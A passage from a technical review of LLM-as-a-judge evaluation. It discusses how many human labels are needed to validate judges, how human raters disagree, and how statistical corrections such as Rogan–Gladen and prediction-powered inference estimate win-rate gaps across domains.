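The study has no human ratings for summarisation, the task with its largest gaps and most striking improvements. For that task, Karouzos and colleagues cite the two earlier studies, but both tested GPT-4 and only one included news. No person has checked GPT-5-nano's judgments, which favour the pseudo-labelled SFT model over the reference on 83% of news articles.

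An LLM judge that agrees with human raters on one task may not agree with them on a similar one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, includes a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Claude's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

### How many items a validation needs

To find out how much a judge distorts a generalisation gap, researchers can compare its win rate with people's on both test sets and subtract one difference from the other. Suppose that they have one human label for each of $n$ items per set, that the judge disagrees with people on a share $d$ of items in both, and that its errors roughly cancel within each set. The 95% margin of error on the judge's contribution to the gap is then about

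$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}.$$

With disagreement on a quarter of the items, this gives:

| Items per test set | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 28 points |
| 60 | 18 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 800 | 5 points |

Karouzos and colleagues used 60 items per forum for question answering. Even with human win rates, that would be too few to show whether the judge had created or hidden gaps of 8 points or less. Some of the gaps for summaries exceed 30 points, and human win rates on 200 items per domain would be enough to rule out the judge as the main cause of gaps that large.

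A second label for the same item helps less than a label for a new one, because it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts. But it does show how much people disagree, so second labels are worth collecting for part of the sample. Using existing preference data, as Kirk and colleagues did in their first check, avoids the cost of new labels, but it tests the judge on other models' summaries, and their accuracy figures don't show which side the errors favoured.

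### When people disagree with each other

These checks treat human verdicts as the standard, but on open-ended tasks that standard depends on whom the researchers ask and how they combine the answers. One study in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found that a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on 51%. When several experts often disagree, almost any verdict will match at least one of them.

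He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in software engineering in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. In one of their three datasets, six people used a 0-to-4 scale to score 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. For only 8.5% of the messages did all six give the same score for how well the message described the change. For nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

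Studies often measure how well a judge agrees with the median human score and compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because the median smooths out individual quirks, while each person is compared with other individuals, whose quirks remain. He et al. instead compared each person with the median of the remaining raters. By this fairer standard, the best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than people overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

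Some judges seemed to outperform human raters on the most disputed items. To test this, the researchers put a person in the judge's place and used only the other raters to decide which items were disputed. On code summaries, that person also seemed to outperform the others. Selecting items on which those raters disagreed lowers their agreement with each other, but not necessarily with an outsider.

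The studies of Reddit and news summaries compare GPT-4 with individual people, so pooling doesn't inflate their results. The software study also uses scores, and pairwise choices may behave differently. But it still weakens the general claim that LLM judges match human raters, which can depend on how researchers calculate the human baseline.

Annotators can also produce very different win rates from the same answers. In the cooking sample, chance agreement between the judge and Annotator 2 was about 71%, which is possible only if both gave at least about 71% of their votes to the same side. For the other two annotators, chance agreement was close to 50%, so their votes must have been split almost evenly. This assumes that the kappas were calculated from verdicts of "model" or "reference" and that the judge's share of wins was similar in all three comparisons. If so, the win rate from Annotator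 2's votes on these 60 items differed from the other two annotators' by at least 15 points.

#### Majorities and votes

When raters disagree, the human win rate can also mean two things: the model's share of all votes, or the share of comparisons in which most raters prefer the model. Suppose 60% of people prefer the model's summary of every Reddit post, and 40% prefer its summary of every news article. The model's share of the votes falls from 60% to 40%, but the win rates from a judge that always predicts the majority's choice would be 100% on Reddit posts and 0% on news articles.

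This judge always agrees with the majority, yet its gap is five times the drop in votes. The exaggeration would be smaller with real prompts, because only some summaries would have a majority in their favour. For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both prompt the judge for the ranking that most people would give. A judge that followed those prompts perfectly would measure majorities, but a developer who wants to know how many readers will be satisfied needs the share of votes.

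#### Experts and non-experts

Where people had rated answers on a scale, all the models that Bavaresco and colleagues tested correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, but they call this speculative. They also warn that a judge and human raters can agree because they share biases.

This is a particular concern for the cooking questions. The study required no expertise from its annotators, so they may have been as convinced as the judge by a confident explanation of how vegetables soak up fat. Experienced cooks might have disagreed with both. Collecting more ratings from similar volunteers wouldn't reveal the problem.

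### Accurate averages and accurate verdicts

A prompt that gives more accurate individual verdicts can still give a less accurate win rate, as happened with the two GPT-4 prompts in the Reddit study. On DPO's summaries, the simple prompt's verdicts matched people's slightly more often than the concise prompt's (70% against 67%), but it put DPO's win rate 11 points below the human figure, compared with 4 points for the concise prompt. A researcher who chose the simple prompt for its higher agreement would have concluded that PPO was better than DPO.

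A judge's overall agreement with reference scores can overstate how well it chooses between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and compared the results with reference scores from an existing dataset. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 within a single prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. Using GPT-5's scores to choose among the four answers captured just 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick.

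Landesberg notes that an overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing models across many prompts. It is weak support for a win rate, though, because a win rate compares the model's output with a reference answer to the same prompt. A judge that could tell only how hard each prompt was might correlate respectably with human scores and still choose between the two answers at random.

Pairwise judging avoids much of this problem. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that scoring answers separately produced ties 59.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% for direct comparison. Direct comparison also captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 21.1% for separate scores. On pairs where the separate scores had tied, the accuracy of direct comparison ranged from 66.3% for answers of similar quality to 94.1% for clearly unequal ones. A validation sample full of easy pairs will therefore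 overstate a judge's accuracy on the close comparisons that often decide which of two training methods comes out ahead.

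## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Researchers can use human labels to correct a judge's win rates as well as to test them. People and the judge both rate a calibration set, and researchers use these ratings to estimate the judge's errors. They then use that estimate to adjust the win rate on a larger set that only the judge has rated. The two main corrections use the labels differently, and each assumes that a different property of the judge is the same on both sets.

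### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. It reverses the formula for the judge's expected win rate. If $\hat p$ is the win rate the judge reports, and $\hat q_0$ and $\hat q_1$ are its specificity and sensitivity on the calibration set, the estimated human win rate is

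$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}.$$

Suppose a judge gives a summarisation model a win rate of 54% on news articles. In the calibration set, people preferred the model's summary for 100 articles and the reference summary for another 100. The judge picked the model's summary for 90 of the first 100 and 30 of the second. The corrected estimate of the win rate is (0.54 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.24/0.60, or 40%.

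The denominator equals Youden's $J$, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. When $J$ is 0.6, a 3-point error in the judge's win rate becomes a 5-point error in the estimate. GPT-4's approximate error rates on DPO's Reddit summaries imply a $J$ of 0.33, which would triple the error. When $J$ is close to zero, the estimate can fall below 0% or above 100%.

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration and test data, but the human win rate can differ between them. Human labels for an old model that usually lost could therefore help correct the judge's win rate for a new model that usually wins, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

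### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures only the judge's average error. People label a random sample of $m$ items from the test set. Let $v_j$ be the judge's verdict on item $j$ and $h_j$ the human verdict, each 1 for the model's output and 0 for the reference. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v_j - h_j).$$

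If people prefer the model's summary on 80 of 200 randomly chosen news articles (40%) and the judge prefers it on 108 (54%), the judge overstates the model's win rate by 14 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the judge's 54% gives 40% again.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar h + \lambda(\hat p - \bar v),$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar v$ are the human and judge win rates on the labelled sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Researchers choose the value that minimises the variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

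PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled items as on the rest. This holds, apart from sampling error, if the labelled items are a random sample from the test set, but it may not hold if they are unusually hard or come from another domain. The average error also depends on the human win rate, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For the earlier example judge (70% specificity, 90% sensitivity), the average error is 6 points at a human win rate of 60% and 14 points at 40%.

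Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with a human win rate of 50% on the test set and between 25% and 75% on the calibration set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. The PPI estimate became biased, and its error at either end of that range is 10 points according to the formula.

### What 200 labels per domain can show

A researcher with human labels from both domains could also ignore the judge and subtract one domain's human win rate from the other's. A correction is worth using only if its margin of error is smaller than that of this subtraction.

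Take the same judge, with human win rates of 60% on Reddit and 40% on news, and 200 human labels in each domain. Suppose that judge verdicts are unlimited, so the judge's own win rates have no sampling error. The variance of a Rogan–Gladen estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of human wins and losses in the calibration set. With 100 of each, the variance is 0.00183 for Reddit and 0.00250 for news. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two, which gives a 95% margin of $1.96\sqrt{0.00433}$, or 12.9 points.

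For PPI with a random sample, the variance is the variance of the judge's error on a single item, divided by 200. This is 0.00088 for Reddit and 0.00100 for news, which gives a margin of 8.5 points. With human labels alone, the variance is $\theta(1-\theta)/200$, or 0.0012 in each domain, and the margin is 9.6 points.

| Method | Margin with 200 labels per domain | Labels per domain for a 5-point margin |
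| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen | 12.9 points | about 1,330 |
| Human labels alone | 9.6 points | about 740 |
| PPI | 8.5 points | about 580 |
| PPI++ | 7.6 points | about 470 |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge. It would still be worse with the best possible split instead of an even one, which would only reduce the margin to 12.4 points. The correction uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates but doesn't use how often people preferred the model in a random sample. PPI uses both, and Chen and colleagues prove that its variance is always smaller than Rogan–Gladen's in large samples.

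An even split also takes more labeling than it appears to. If people prefer the model on 40% of news articles, they have to label about 250 articles to find 100 wins.

PPI's benefit depends on having many more judge verdicts than human labels. With 1,000 further prompts in each domain instead of an unlimited supply, PPI's margin rises to 9.5 points, almost the same as with human labels alone. PPI++ still has a smaller margin, at 8.0 points.

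Lee and colleagues made the same comparison between the Rogan–Gladen correction and human labels alone, using real judges. On Chatbot Arena comparisons involving an early open model, Alpaca-13B, none of the seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to have lower variance than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold. On AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini exceeded the threshold, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat human labels at any win rate. The comparison didn't include PPI, so these results don't rule out that PPI could improve on human labels alone.

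The correction removed most of the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the Chatbot Arena data used for calibration, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time for all six chatbots. But the intervals for a single win rate were 18 to 27 points wide, even before subtracting one win rate from another.

Noise from the correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. The table adds corrected win rates to Lee and colleagues' ranking test and shows how often each method matched the full human ranking.

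| Judge | Share of data used for calibration | Raw | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correction helped the two judges whose raw rankings were poor. It hurt GPT-4.1 until the calibration set was larger.

### How many labels a judge can save

For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible in large samples without further assumptions. With unlimited judge verdicts, that variance is

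$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The judge therefore saves a share $\rho^2$ of the human labels. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.39 on Reddit and 0.35 on news, so 200 labels per domain do the work of about 316.

The saving has a limit when a judge is no more accurate than a very simple rule. Let $a$ be the share of items on which people and the judge both prefer the model, $b$ the share on which only people do, $c$ the share on which only the judge does, and $d$ the share on which both prefer the reference. A rule that always chooses the model agrees with people on $a+b$ of the items, and the judge agrees with them on $a+d$. If the judge does no better than the rule, $d$ is at most $b$. For any judge with a positive $J$,

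$$\rho^2 = \frac{(ad-bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)} \le \frac{d}{b+d} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

A judge that does no better than always choosing the reference can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, whatever correction a researcher uses. On questions with an answer key, the same limit applies to a judge that marks answers no more accurately than the tested model produces them, because marking every answer "correct" is right exactly as often as the tested model is. This is a particular problem for evaluating the strongest models, since a more accurate judge may not exist.

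A judge that beats the rule doesn't necessarily save many human labels. The example judge agrees with people on 82% of Reddit items, compared with 60% for always choosing the model. It still saves less than two fifths of the labels. In the small human check by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts imply savings of between 4% and 17%. Those figures are rough, since each comes from 25 prompts, but they suggest that a judge can't replace many human labels when people often disagree about which summary is better.

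### Using Reddit labels to correct news

Labelling one domain and using the result for both appears to reduce the labelling needed the most. Suppose the researcher has 200 labels from Reddit and none from news. If the judge's error rates are the same in both domains, the corrected gap is the judge's gap divided by $J$, with a margin of 3.6 points. Errors in the estimated specificity mostly cancel because they move both corrected win rates in the same direction. Separate calibrations use twice as many labels in total and give a margin of 12.9 points.

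This precision depends entirely on the assumption that the error rates are equal. The table applies a Reddit calibration to the three invented cases used earlier to show how judge errors distort a gap. In all three, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on Reddit.

| Specificity and sensitivity on news | Human gap | Judge's gap | Rogan–Gladen, Reddit labels | PPI, Reddit labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
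| 70%, 90% | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 60%, 90% | 20 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 90%, 60% | 0 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

PPI doesn't change the gap, because it subtracts the same average error from both win rates. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer in the first row, recovers only half the gap in the second, and makes a false gap much larger in the third. The margin of error doesn't reflect these mistakes; in the second row, it is less than 2 points either side of the wrong answer.

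Fiedler shows that tuning $\lambda$ can't avoid the problem. PPI++ is unbiased with labels from a different source only if $\lambda = 1/J$, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that a judge's comparisons carry no information about how much of its preference for a feature, such as better formatting, reflects quality and how much is bias, so collecting more comparisons can't separate the two. The paper proposes testing any assumption about how much is bias with a few trusted labels for each judge, feature and task.

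### Using one model's labels to correct another

The same problem arises when two tested models share a calibration. Fiedler tried several corrections on the biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the raw verdicts had put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 although it was more accurate. These are the results for Gemma 3's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead in points | 95% interval |
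| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so Mistral Large could barely distinguish right from wrong answers by Gemma 3. Applying separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use.

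The PPI++ estimate had the right sign, but its interval did not contain the true lead. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, which probably favoured Gemma 3 by chance. Using Gemma 4 as the judge gave almost the same estimate, +13.7 points, which fits that explanation.

Even in maths, where the judge's error rates for the two models weren't significantly different, the shared correction still put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points, although the models were almost equal. The lack of a significant difference in error rates is therefore a weak reason to use the same correction for both models, especially when they perform similarly.

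### Audits of recalibration across domains

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well corrections carry over between eight domains, including mathematics, summarisation and programming. Small models answered 40 questions per domain, and 13 judges gave the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction to the probabilities in one domain and applied it in another, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

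Temperature scaling corrects a judge's probabilities with a single number that makes them all more or less extreme. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts them up or down. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Before correction, the Brier score averaged 0.414 over the 448 transfers in the main experiment, which used eight small open judges.

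| Correction | Source of labels | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | The seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | Target domain, 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | Target domain, 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |

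Sixteen labels from the target domain were at least as useful as labels from all seven other domains combined. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with better raw scores, and Platt scaling fitted on labels from another domain made their scores worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge, Platt scaling worsened the average Brier score by 0.052 when fitted on labels from another domain and improved it by the same amount when fitted on target labels.

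Afrin and Shihab also checked whether a large difference in the tested model's accuracy between domains predicts that a correction will fail. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. By analogy, a small difference in accuracy between Reddit and news would be weak evidence that a judge calibration fitted on Reddit still works on news.

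No method can guarantee a good correction without labels from the new domain or further assumptions. Two new domains could have identical texts and judge scores, even though 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. A method that uses only texts and scores must give the same probability of a correct answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

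This is the most direct test of carrying a calibration to a new domain, but it wasn't a win-rate study. The judges scored single answers instead of comparing pairs, and the correct labels came from rules, such as matching an answer key or running a program's tests, not from human raters. Correcting probabilities is also a different task from correcting an average, so the 16-label result doesn't mean that 16 human labels are enough to measure a gap.

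### Reweighting

Another approach is to give more weight to source items that resemble the target. If long texts make up 10% of the labelled set and 50% of the new one, each labelled long text counts five times. In general, the weight for a text $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}.$$

Reweighting works if the same text would get the same labels in both domains, and if the source contains examples of everything that appears in the target. When Afrin and Shihab constructed data that met both conditions, reweighting lowered the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, which was as good as the score from weights calculated from the true probabilities.

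Weighting had no effect on the real domains, where the Brier score was 0.362 both with and without it. A simple classifier could separate the source and target questions almost perfectly, so there was hardly any overlap to reweight. The estimated weights were nearly equal, which left the original correction in place. Reddit posts and news articles are probably just as easy to tell apart, and weighting labelled posts cannot make up for a lack of labelled news articles.

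*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found a similar failure when reweighting one model's answers to predict how good another model's would be. The study used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five versions of a chatbot, with GPT-5's scores as the standard in place of human ones. Reweighting ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, about what chance would give. Generating new answers from each version and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time.

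The effective sample size, a common check on weights, would not have revealed either failure. It estimates how many equally weighted items would give the same precision, and it falls when a few items dominate. It was 23.9 out of 24 in a typical transfer between domains, and over 80% of the maximum in the chatbot experiment after the researchers stabilised the weights. It can be high even when the old data doesn't cover the new, because it only measures how evenly the weights are spread.

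Landesberg and Narayan recommend a small audit instead. They calibrate the judge on one version, collect some trusted labels for each of the others, and test whether the average difference between label and corrected score is zero. Three versions passed, but one designed to be unhelpful failed, with labels averaging 0.31 below the corrected scores.

The same audit would work for a new domain, but a small one can detect only large failures. With 50 news labels, the estimate of the example judge's average error has a margin of about 12 points. The audit would often miss a 10-point change, so those labels are better used to make a new correction for news.

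### Adjusting for random shifts

If a researcher has no labels from the new domain but has data from many earlier ones, past errors can show how wrong the judge might be. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, treat the error in each domain as a random draw from a normal distribution. They estimate its mean $\bar b$ and variance $\gamma^2$ from earlier domains, after removing the part of the variation that sampling noise explains. The interval for a new domain is

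$$\hat p - \bar b \pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \gamma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance of the new estimate. More judge verdicts reduce $\sigma^2$ but not $\gamma^2$. Suppose a judge's win rates have been 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between domains. If it reports 54% for a new domain, the estimate is 49%, with a margin of almost 16 points even if the number of verdicts is unlimited.

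The Meta researchers tested this adjustment on comments from 25 online publications, using a text classifier instead of an LLM judge. They calculated an interval for each publication's share of toxic comments and compared it with one based on human labels. The two intervals overlapped for 64% of publications before the adjustment and 96% after it. But the adjustment also widened the average interval from 0.5 to 1.3 times the width of the one from human labels.

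This method requires human and judge win rates from many domains, and most generalisation studies use only two or three. It also assumes that the judge's error in a new domain resembles its error in the earlier ones. A company that evaluates its summariser on dozens of kinds of document could use the method to decide which new kinds most need human labels.

### Measuring a gap with human labels

Since neither reweighting nor past data can replace labels from the new domain, researchers need human labels for a random sample of each test set. They also need separate labels for each tested model, because a judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it is scoring. Comparing two models on Reddit and news, with 200 labels per model on each test set, takes 800 labels.

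If all four samples are independent and the error rates and win rates are those of the earlier example, the difference between the two models' gaps has a margin of error of 13.6 points with human labels alone and 10.8 with PPI++. This many labels could confirm or refute the 39-point difference between the SFT and PPO gaps that Karouzos and colleagues found for Llama, but couldn't separate methods whose gaps differ by a few points, as in most of the results from Kirk and colleagues. Using the same prompts for both models usually narrows the margin, because an unusually hard article tends to lower both win rates.

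The same labels can be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and domain, and Fiedler recommends publishing these estimates with intervals. With 200 random labels per domain, the change in the example judge's specificity between Reddit and news has a margin of error of 13 points. A 10-point fall could therefore easily go unnoticed, though it is enough to halve the gap after a Reddit-only correction. Even if the error rates look similar across domains, it is safer to correct each domain with its own labels than to pool them.

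Error rates can also vary within a domain, for example between short and long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group of answers separately and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of its method for judges whose accuracy varies across a test set. This variation matters less for PPI because a random sample already includes each group in roughly the right proportion.

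The published interval should be for the gap, since readers can't easily work it out from two separate intervals. Fiedler uses a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. Each repetition redraws the labelled and unlabelled prompts, keeps both models' answers to a prompt together, and recalculates the correction. The spread of the results includes uncertainty from both the estimate of the judge's errors and the choice of prompts.

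A second judge can make the interval narrower. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to several predictors with different costs. The method chooses which predictors to use for each item and collects human labels more often where the estimated error is larger. A labelled item that had a one-in-five chance of being labelled counts five times in the correction, which keeps the estimate unbiased. In experiments that included checks of AI-written hospital summaries, the method could give narrower intervals than a single predictor, but the benefit varied with costs and budgets.

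Comparing two judges can also reveal a bad calibration when only one domain has labels. If both are calibrated on the same Reddit labels and their corrected gaps on news differ by more than sampling error can explain, at least one judge's error rates must have changed on news. If the gaps match, both judges' error rates may still have changed in the same way, and only news labels could show this.
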